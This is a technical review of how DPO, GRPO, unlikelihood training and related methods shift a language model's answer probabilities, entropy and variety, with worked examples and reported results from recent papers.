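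Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, apply this rule to reinforcement learning. Averaged over the model's own samples, a policy-gradient step changes each score by η p_i A_i, where A_i is the answer's advantage. In a variant called the natural policy gradient, the factor p_i drops out and the rule becomes

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p_i,\ A_i\big)$$

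Entropy falls when a model's likely answers are better than average and rises when they are worse. If a model says that Lisbon is in Spain 70% of the time and in Portugal 30% of the time, training it on answers marked right or wrong first raises entropy by bringing the two probabilities closer together. Once "Portugal" becomes the more common answer, further training lowers entropy by widening the gap between them.

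Most models start reinforcement learning with some skill, so their likely answers tend to be the better ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive for most of training and matched the changes in entropy, which dropped sharply near the start. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two. It attributes this to the derivation's assumption of plain gradient steps. Real training uses a different optimiser, so the scores don't move by the amounts in the formula. The general rule for Δz still holds for small changes, but advantages alone may predict Δz poorly.

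Cui and colleagues used the rule to design two methods that limit the updates on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov blocks the update for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running the methods in a reinforcement-learning library, reports average benchmark gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. But preserving entropy does not reliably improve benchmark scores. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on a mathematics benchmark within 400 steps and never recovered. With another method, GTPO, entropy fell close to zero early in training, yet the model still ended at 71.0%.

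### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) called the flow of probability towards the most likely answer the "squeezing effect". They proved that it occurs in a simple classifier with a softmax output, then illustrated it with 50 options. When all the options were about equally likely, the probability taken from a rejected one spread evenly over the rest. When the model favoured a group of seven and the most likely of them was rejected, most of the probability went to others in that group. When the rejected option instead had a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely option gained and everything else fell steeply, including the rest of the favoured group.

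Off-policy DPO can create the last of these situations, because the model being trained may assign very low probability to the rejected answers. To test whether squeezing happens in off-policy DPO, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions, and random sentences. All of these probabilities eventually fell during DPO. Those of the rejected answers fell faster than those of the chosen ones, so the loss kept decreasing.

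To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers rose more slowly during SFT, from −130 to −90. The recorded tokens do not necessarily form a readable answer, because the model predicted each one from the chosen text before it. The rise does show that the model became much more certain about its next token, which would normally make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

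When SFT before DPO ran longer, the probabilities of the other answers fell faster during DPO. SFT concentrates probability on the example answers and eventually pushes the rejected ones further down, and both changes strengthen squeezing. The model may therefore lose more variety during DPO after longer SFT, even with the same preference pairs.

Ren and Sutherland connect squeezing to repetition. As the most likely tokens gain probability, the model can get stuck repeating common phrases. In one of their examples, it thanks the user over and over until the text ends. They connect hallucination to SFT instead. When they trained a model on the answer to one question, that answer also became more likely as a response to other questions in the training set. A model could therefore answer one question with facts that belong to another. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because they did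 not measure how often the model made false statements.

DPO scales each step by a coefficient that shrinks as training separates a pair, but this doesn't work well for rejected answers that were unlikely from the start. No pair is separated when training begins, so a rejected answer that the model would almost never give gets the same coefficient as a common one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images as input, traces squeezing to such "easy negatives" and finds that the shrinking is often too weak to suppress their gradients.

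It is less clear how much variety a full training pipeline loses this way. Many of Olmo 3's rejected answers came from a much smaller outside model, yet its Think version lost little variety during DPO. This doesn't refute the theory, because Think had already lost most of its variety by then. But off-policy rejections alone are not enough to predict how much variety a model will lose.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

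The three-city example includes only a rejection, but DPO also raises a chosen answer. When both answers are single tokens, much of the softmax effect cancels. If raters prefer Kyoto to Lima, the push for Kyoto lowers Lisbon's score by η times Lisbon's probability, and the push against Lima raises it by the same amount. The net effect is that Kyoto's score rises by η and Lima's falls by η. Kyoto becomes more likely because no other score has risen.

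In longer answers, the cancellation stops after the first token where the answers differ, because the model predicts later tokens from different preceding text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation, crediting Razin and colleagues, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar.

But the chosen answer can also lose probability when both answers are single tokens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked models to reply with one token to say whether they agreed with a statement. They first trained each model on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

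| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space before it; also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; also "yes", "Yeah" |

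The largest fall, in the first row, is mostly harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing the same reply. The rows with similar chosen and rejected tokens are more worrying. Training a model to answer "No" instead of "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement "catastrophic" when, as here, probability moves to answers much worse than the chosen one.

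Squeezing cannot be the whole cause, since in this setting the softmax alone would make the chosen token more likely. Razin and colleagues trace the fall to the way tokens share an internal representation. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers h, and each token v has its own list W_v. The token's score is the inner product of the two, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A DPO step moves h towards the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' lists, which changes every token's score by an amount proportional to

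$$W_v \cdot (W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose each list has just one number, which measures agreement: +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so moving h by 1 in that direction adds 2 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from "No" and 3 from "Never". If the model started at 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", it would now say "Yes" 86% of the time and "No" 13%. The loss would still fall, because it depends only on the ratio of "No" to "Never", which would have risen from 17 to 46. This simplified calculation leaves out changes to the tokens' own lists, which push "No" back up, but the experiments show that this push can be too weak to prevent the drop.

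For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_{\text{chosen}} \cdot H_{\text{rejected}} - \lVert H_{\text{chosen}} \rVert^2$$

Here each H is the sum of the model's internal representations at every position in the answer. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers sorted preference pairs by this score and ran DPO on 512 pairs at a time. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the chosen answers lost more probability in the groups with higher scores, in every model tested. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely. The amount of wording that differed between the two answers did not predict which groups' chosen answers would lose probability.

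These results weaken the claim that DPO must lower the chosen answers' likelihood. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument for that claim, which is that the expected log-ratio between the trained and reference models is the negative of a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. But that expectation is an average over all the answers the reference model would give, so a particular set of chosen answers can still become more likely, as those in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups did.

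### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every request in the training set. They ranked refusals above answers that complied. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

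Although the training was meant only to increase refusals, they fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama on the training requests, with similar drops on new ones. For more than 70% of the requests, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so DPO was favouring one polite refusal over another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved away from both.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more pairs the refusal rate fell again. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both tended to have high scores. Training on either type alone reduced refusals, so the harm didn't come only from rejecting good answers.

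The finding matters for diversity because similar pairs are common in open-ended tasks. A rater may prefer one of two good travel recommendations only for its wording. DPO then lowers the probability of an answer that the model represents much like the chosen one, and some of that probability can go to a worse answer. Dropping such pairs avoids this, but also discards whatever the model could learn from comparing similar answers.

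### On-policy rejections

One way to reduce squeezing is to reject only answers that the model is likely to give. In the three-city example, the rejected answer would often be Lisbon and rarely Atlantis, so the freed probability would spread more widely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason on-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO, though they suspect there are others.

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the refusal rate collapsed even though the models had written both answers themselves, which made the pairs on-policy at the start of training. Using on-policy pairs reduces the number of very unlikely rejected answers, but it can increase the number of pairs with very similar answers, since both answers come from the same model.

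Displacement also occurs in GRPO, which draws new answers as training proceeds. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes runs in which correct answers gained little probability or lost some. It traces the problem to particular tokens in the wrong answers, because penalizing them also lowers the probability of the correct answers. Weakening the penalty on those tokens reduced the problem and improved mathematical reasoning.

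*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that in an extreme case every sampled answer can lose probability, including the correct ones. If g_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability, its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_i \mid x) = \eta \sum_j A_j\, (g_i \cdot g_j)$$

Suppose there is one correct answer with advantage +1 and one wrong answer with advantage −1. Their log-probability gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9. Before scaling by the learning rate, the correct answer's update adds 1 to its own log-probability, but the wrong answer's update subtracts 1.8, so the correct answer becomes less likely. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody sampled, which could be better or worse.

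### Holding up the chosen answer

Ren and Sutherland's own fix is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down answers that already have very low probability. In their tests on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely tokens gained less probability during DPO than under the usual procedure, and the other answers lost probability more slowly.

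The evidence that the extended version gives better answers comes from comparisons judged by two language models. Before DPO, the judges preferred its answers in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 preferred them in 69% and Claude 3 Haiku in 60%. The researchers removed answers that had broken down into repetition, so these figures exclude the failure they attribute to squeezing. They say this failure was less common with their method.

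The fix also has a drawback if the rejected answers are harmful, since SFT teaches the model to produce them and DPO may not fully undo this. The thesis suggests SFT on a range of valid alternatives instead. This might increase variety more directly, because the model would learn to give several good answers before DPO pushed any of them down.

Developers can also add an SFT term to the DPO loss, so that each step directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In the safety experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more. Neither result measures variety. An SFT term could reduce variety, because the model can lower that part of the loss by concentrating probability on the particular answers in the training set.

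### Weakening the rejection

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the strength of a rejection once the rejected answer has become unlikely. Their gate is a number g that multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. At s = 0.20, g is about 0.99 and the rejection keeps almost its full strength. At s = 0.10, g is one half, and at s = 0.02 it is about 0.02. Because the gate also slows the growth of the measured gap between the two answers, training continues to push the chosen answer up for longer.

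They compared this method with several others on Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023. DPO-Shift adjusts the weight of all rejections on the same schedule. IPO changes the loss to target a fixed gap between the answers, and Cal-DPO adds a term that keeps the model's implied rewards near a target. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model after ordinary SFT.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
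|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A change of −27.55 means a typical unrelated answer became about a trillion times less likely, while a change of −1.42 means it became about a quarter as likely. Ordinary DPO therefore produced one of the largest gaps while suppressing nearly all other answers. SFT on both answers helped the unrelated answers somewhat but did not help the chosen ones, a much weaker result than Ren and Sutherland's win rates suggest.

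Cal-DPO also avoids the collapse without the gate, and does almost as well for the chosen answers. A second version of the gate never reduces a rejection below about 44% of its full strength, and it still raised the chosen answers by 1.30, so the gate may not need to remove nearly all of a rejection's strength.

A possible drawback is that the model learns less from weakened rejections. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of the chosen and rejected answers in DPO. It found that the rejected answers had no clear effect on where training led the model's responses to familiar kinds of prompts, but did affect its responses to unfamiliar kinds later in training. By then many rejected answers have become unlikely, so a gate would weaken them just when they might help. Even so, Mouiche and Bahi's judges consistently preferred the gated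 versions' answers across 32 comparisons.

### Sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, train with a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation. The standard method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. Luo and colleagues make this temporary move only in the output layer, which adds almost no computation.

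Their analysis uses the same kind of simple classifier as Ren and Sutherland's. It splits the difference between the model's probabilities and the rejected option into separate components, each with a curvature λ that measures how quickly the gradient changes in that direction. A rejection multiplies each component by roughly

$$1 + a\,(\lambda + c\,\lambda^2)$$

where a is the size of the step and c the strength of the sharpness correction. With no correction, c is 0 and the components with the highest curvature grow fastest, which Luo and colleagues identify as the source of squeezing. A negative c slows them most. If a is 0.5 and c is −1, growth falls from 20% to 12% where λ is 0.4, but only from 5% to 4.5% where λ is 0.1. The usual positive correction makes squeezing worse for rejected answers, although it helps with chosen ones.

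The researchers tested the prediction on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, tracking the probabilities of the chosen, rejected and most likely answers. With the correction, the chosen answers became more likely, the rejected ones fell more slowly, and the most likely answers stopped gaining probability. They also report better benchmark performance for DPO on three models. They treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but their classifier has fixed internal representations, so it leaves out the movement of h that turned "No" into "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' account.

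### Probability is not yet variety

Most of the evidence for these fixes is answer probabilities and win rates, along with refusal rates in the safety experiment. None of the results described here for a DPO fix counts how many different good answers the model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. Win rates don't measure this variety because they don't compare a model's answers with each other.

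The probabilities come closer to measuring variety, but they can also mislead. In the three-city example, if Lisbon is the chosen answer in the training data, a method that raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.90 protects the chosen answer but makes the model less varied. A method that stops unrelated answers from losing probability may mostly preserve text that doesn't answer the question. The probability of the most likely answer, which stopped rising under sharpness-aware training, is the best sign of preserved variety among these measures, though it reflects wording as well as ideas.

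Researchers could run a direct test by training copies of one model on the same pairs, some with a fix and some without, until judges rated the copies' answers equally good. They would then draw many answers to each prompt from every copy and count the distinct good ones.

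## What does a model learn from a rejected answer that a good answer does not teach?

One of the earliest methods for training language models on negative examples used them to increase variety, though rejections can also make a model's answers narrower. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) worked with small dialogue models that answered many different messages with "I don't know". They tracked how often each reply came up in recent batches. When a reply made up more than a set share, such as 1%, they lowered its probability and raised the probability of the reply a person had given.

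On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the most common reply fell from 37.4% of all replies to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the human data. The entropy of three-word sequences rose from 2.42 to 6.03, compared with 9.65 for people. Human raters preferred the new replies in 36.4% of comparisons and the old ones in 18.3%, and rated the rest as ties. This fits the three-city example, where rejecting the favourite spread probability more evenly. But He and Glass always took the model's most likely reply, so they measured variety across prompts, not among replies to the same prompt.

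They also found that penalising some hostile sentences made similar ones less likely to be triggered. Before the penalty, a search for trigger prompts could make 27.8% of 500 hostile sentences likely. After they penalised those sentences, it could do so for 3.8%. For 500 similar sentences kept out of training, the share fell from 27.6% to 13.4%.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used negative examples to reduce repetition. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. Each step lowers that token's score by ηp, while the plain rejection in the three-city example lowered it by η(1 − p). The reduction therefore shrinks as the token becomes rare,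 and rejecting Atlantis five times would change almost nothing. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2020) extended the method to overused words and logical contradictions.

A rejection can also penalise the harmless parts of an answer. All of He and Glass's rejected replies contained the end-of-sentence marker, so their models began to write long, ungrammatical replies until He and Glass cut the penalty on that marker to a tenth. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning, where flawed and sound arguments share most of their ordinary words. It adds that the unlikelihood loss grows without limit as the model's probability for a token approaches 1, so penalising even a comma can destabilise training.

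*The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) paired each rejected token with a replacement drawn from the model's own most likely tokens, and trained the model to score the replacement higher than the rejected token. Given toxic messages, the original model replied safely 59.4% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, one round of the new method to 94.5%, and further training on the model's own labelled replies to 99.9%. All three sample replies the paper prints for the new method begin with "I'm sorry". The researchers checked for bland replies only in ordinary conversation, so they could have missed a model that gave the same apology to every insult.

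### Separating wrong examples from right ones

In these experiments the same weights learned from both good and bad examples, which makes it hard to tell what the bad ones contributed. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, kept them apart. They added two separate sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to one base model. They trained the positive adapter on questions with correct answers, and the negative adapter, in the same way, on questions with wrong answers. Their combined model, Likra, scores each possible answer a to a question q by

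$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_{+}(a \mid q) - \log P_{-}(a \mid q)$$

and chooses the highest. One of their questions asks which substance is a compound. The correct option is table salt, and salt water is a tempting mistake. Suppose the positive adapter gives table salt a probability of 0.20 and salt water 0.25, while the negative adapter gives them 0.10 and 0.40. The positive adapter alone would choose salt water. The ratios are 2 for table salt and about 0.6 for salt water, so Likra chooses table salt.

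Hamdan and Yuret tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the right continuation of a short description. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
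| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Likra's accuracy on ARC jumped by nearly 15 percentage points when the number of wrong examples rose from 64 to 128, which took only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of correct examples in ordinary SFT added less than one point on average. Likra did about as well when the base model, with no further training, replaced the positive adapter, so the correct examples contributed little.

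To see why, Hamdan and Yuret tracked the likelihoods of different kinds of answers to the test questions. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely but barely reduced the likelihood of the most tempting wrong ones. Training the negative adapter on wrong answers made tempting wrong answers much more likely and correct answers less likely, even though its training data included no correct answers. Subtracting the negative adapter's score therefore helps separate correct answers from tempting wrong ones. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot teach a model the facts needed for other questions, so the base model must already contain them.

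The jump is steep partly because Likra starts at chance accuracy, while SFT starts from the base model's 60%. Likra's two adapters are identical before training, so every answer scores zero. This lower starting point doesn't explain why Likra finishes so far ahead. The negative adapter may learn how wrong options are typically written as well as which claims are false. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings.

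### Why plausible mistakes teach more

Hamdan and Yuret also took wrong answers from different sources: the same question's options, other science questions, or HellaSwag, where "Which substance is a compound?" might be paired with "is playing the piano". The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more accurate Likra became. Even unrelated wrong answers raised its accuracy to 70%, compared with 66% for SFT, so Likra's gain can't come only from learning about particular mistakes. A model may give a phrase such as "salt water" a high probability simply because the phrase is common, and dividing by a second model's probability cancels some of that advantage.

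A model should learn more from the rejection of a plausible mistake than an implausible one. If a question has one right answer and the model gives a wrong answer probability p, learning that this answer is wrong provides −log₂(1 − p) bits of information, which is the unlikelihood loss in different units. Ruling out an answer with probability 0.6 provides 1.3 bits, while ruling out one with probability 0.001 provides about 0.001 bits.

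*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. A properly formatted solution with a wrong answer received a reward of 1, plus bonuses for coherent reasoning and for a high quality score from a reward model. A correct solution received only the coherence bonus, and a badly formatted one received −1. In one example, the reward model gave the trained model's wrong solution 3.34 and a correct solution 3.21. The trained model's wrong solutions mostly contained false facts or misapplied theorems within an orderly argument, whereas ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained errors of logic.

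The researchers then ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning, using each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The table gives the average over seven tests.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary mistakes | DPO with plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

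The paper's printed averages are lower because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight. The abstract also claims a 2.03% improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that figure matches the printed gap over a version further trained to imitate wrong solutions. The gain over reinforcement learning alone is at most 0.6 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse on three of the seven tests. The results show more clearly that plausible mistakes avoided the harm that ordinary ones caused.

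Razin and colleagues found that DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers when the model represents them similarly. This may happen with plausible mistakes, such as a solution that differs from a correct one by a single false theorem. Likra avoids this because its negative adapter cannot change the positive adapter's probabilities. Di and colleagues' accuracy scores don't show whether their chosen solutions became less likely, or whether the models used fewer methods after training.

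### Choosing an answer and writing one

Likra's results come entirely from multiple-choice tests, where the right answer is always on the list, but a model that writes freely has to produce that answer itself. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) measured the gap between recognizing a right answer and producing one by giving models answer options for questions they had answered wrongly in their own words. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the right option in at least three of four orderings on 52% to 60% of these questions.

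Likra's score is also poorly suited to generating text. Suppose the positive adapter gives some odd string a probability of 10⁻¹² and the negative adapter gives it 10⁻¹⁵. The ratio is 1,000, far above the 2 for table salt, even though both adapters make the string extremely unlikely. Such strings don't appear in a list of four sensible options, but a search over all possible text would find them. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that the two-part design makes generation difficult, and recommend it for checking answers and detecting hallucinations. The tests also don't measure variety, since each question has only one correct option.

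### Rejected answers inside DPO

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates the two kinds of example in ordinary DPO, where they share the same weights. The researchers trained a model, recorded its final answers to new prompts, and then went back to checkpoints saved during training. For the chosen and rejected parts of the DPO gradient separately, they calculated

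$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

where L_end is low when the checkpoint gives the final answers a high probability, and L_part is the chosen or rejected part of the loss. A positive δ means that a small step on that part alone would move the checkpoint towards the final answers.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. The rejected answers had a clear effect only on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the chosen answers first moved Pythia towards its final answers while the rejected ones moved it away, but these effects later reversed. Qwen showed a similar reversal. The researchers suggest that rejections may therefore help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

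The evidence for that benefit is indirect, because δ measures movement towards the answers the model ended with, whether or not they were good. However, win rates fell when the researchers removed the rejected part early in training, when it was pushing the model away from its final answers. Win rates also fell when they removed the chosen part late in training, when that part was pushing the model away from those answers. Each part therefore seems to restrain the other usefully. A more direct test of generalisation would remove the rejected part late in training and measure the quality of answers to unfamiliar prompts.

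They then shifted weight gradually from the chosen part to the rejected part, which improved win rates on all three models tested. This is nearly the opposite of Mouiche and Bahi's gate, which weakens rejections as the rejected answers become unlikely. Both methods improved on standard DPO according to language model judges, so win rates alone don't show which is better.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the penalised answers pushed the model away from its final answers throughout training. The researchers interpret this as a sign that penalties sustain exploration by stopping the model from settling too quickly. If so, penalties might also preserve variety, but the researchers recorded only one answer per prompt, so their results can't show whether this happens.

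### A rejection names no replacement

Rejecting an answer makes it less likely but doesn't show the model what to say instead. Suppose two models complete "The capital of Portugal is". The first gives Porto 60%, Lisbon 30% and Braga 10%. The second gives Porto 60%, Braga 30% and Lisbon 10%. If training rejects Porto until it almost disappears, the squeezing effect leaves the first model with more than 75% on Lisbon and the second with more than 75% on Braga. The same feedback corrects the first model but leaves the second with a different wrong answer. Training on "Lisbon" as a correct example would move both models towards the right answer.

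Pairing the rejected answer with a replacement from the model's own predictions doesn't remove this dependence. After rejecting Porto, the second model would usually draw Braga. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model already good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives, and small models often aren't. *The Shape of Wisdom* gave a 1-billion-parameter model the options for questions it had answered wrongly, and the model reliably chose the right one for only 6% of those questions.

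A model can also learn the content of the rejected text. In a specially designed experiment, *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) found that a small model guessed passwords 13% more often than chance, even though it had seen them only in penalised examples.

A stronger model can supply the missing replacement. For problems that a small model always gets wrong, *Learning What to Learn* (2026) selects a near-miss and has a teacher model diagnose the error. It defines a near-miss as a wrong response with a real attempt at reasoning and a definite final answer. Unlike an empty or garbled response, a near-miss gives the teacher a complete line of reasoning to examine.

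## Does punishing only wrong answers preserve variety in reasoning?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models trained with RLVR with their base models. According to Zhu and colleagues, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but they often lost this advantage when the models were given many attempts, and some did worse than their base models. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, rather than teaching it new reasoning.

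*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later qualified this by measuring pass@k up to k = 8,192. Its GRPO model led the base model by 9.5 points at one attempt and by 5.1 points at 1,024. It fell behind somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, far more than most users would draw. With a modified reward, the trained model stayed ahead at every k reported, so the reversal is not inevitable. Some of the base model's success at very large k may also be luck, because only the final answer is checked, and over thousands of attempts a wrong argument will sometimes reach the right number.

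Zhu and colleagues asked which half of the training causes the loss: the rewards for correct answers or the penalties for wrong ones.

### Training on one kind of mark

They ran two partial versions of RLVR: reward-only training, which used only the model's correct solutions and made them more likely, and penalty-only training, which used only the wrong ones and made them less likely. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained. Both trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and wrote eight solutions to each. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved.

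| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO, which uses both | 76.3 | 95.5 |

Training with penalties alone improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without giving the model correct solutions to imitate. Reward-only training fell behind the base model by the fourth attempt, and GRPO by the sixteenth. Penalty-only training never fell behind, but it only matched the base model at 128 and 256 attempts. On MATH, the penalties made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't increase the number it could solve given many attempts.

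On AIME 2025, a harder competition, penalty-only training reached 53.3% at 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for the base model and 43.3% for reward-only training. AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead over the base model is just two problems, which is weaker evidence than the MATH results.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy on test problems during training. It dropped quickly under reward-only training but stayed close to the base model's level throughout penalty-only training. It fell gradually to levels in between under GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict the reward an unfinished answer will get. A KL penalty cannot explain why penalty-only training preserved entropy, because only GRPO and PPO used one.

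Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers, and in that mode it solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on one attempt. The researchers switched the mode off for training and testing. With it off, the model reached 94.0% after penalty-only training and 93.9% after GRPO. Reward-only training brought no improvement, and on MATH it lowered pass@k. It seems to have strengthened the way the model was already answering, while penalties let a better way emerge. But the model was already capable of that better way, so this result provides little evidence about whether penalties can teach a new skill.

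### The same average, with less noise

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at single updates. A reward lowers the scores of all alternatives to the sampled tokens, including those that lead to other correct solutions, while a penalty raises those scores.

Penalty-only training also mostly avoids the squeezing that comes from rejecting unlikely answers, because the model generates the wrong solutions itself and most penalties fall on its common mistakes. The probabilities of tokens the model is nearly certain of change very little, so training can make a bad step less likely without much effect on the ordinary words around it. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for that mistake stop.

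This explanation is incomplete, however, because the two versions have the same objective. Reward-only training maximises the probability of a correct answer and penalty-only training minimises the probability of a wrong one, and these probabilities sum to one. The two updates are therefore identical when averaged over everything the model might write.

Suppose a model recommends Lisbon with probability 0.30 and Kyoto with 0.20, and gives a useless answer with 0.50. The table shows how one sampled answer changes the scores at a step size of 1.

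| Training and sampled answer | Chance | Lisbon | Kyoto | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, Lisbon | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Rewards only, Kyoto | 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 |
| Penalties only, useless | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.50 |

With both kinds of training, each sample on average raises Lisbon's score by 0.15 and Kyoto's by 0.10, and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.25. Lisbon's lead over Kyoto grows by 0.05 either way, so penalties do not remove the drift towards the more common correct answer.

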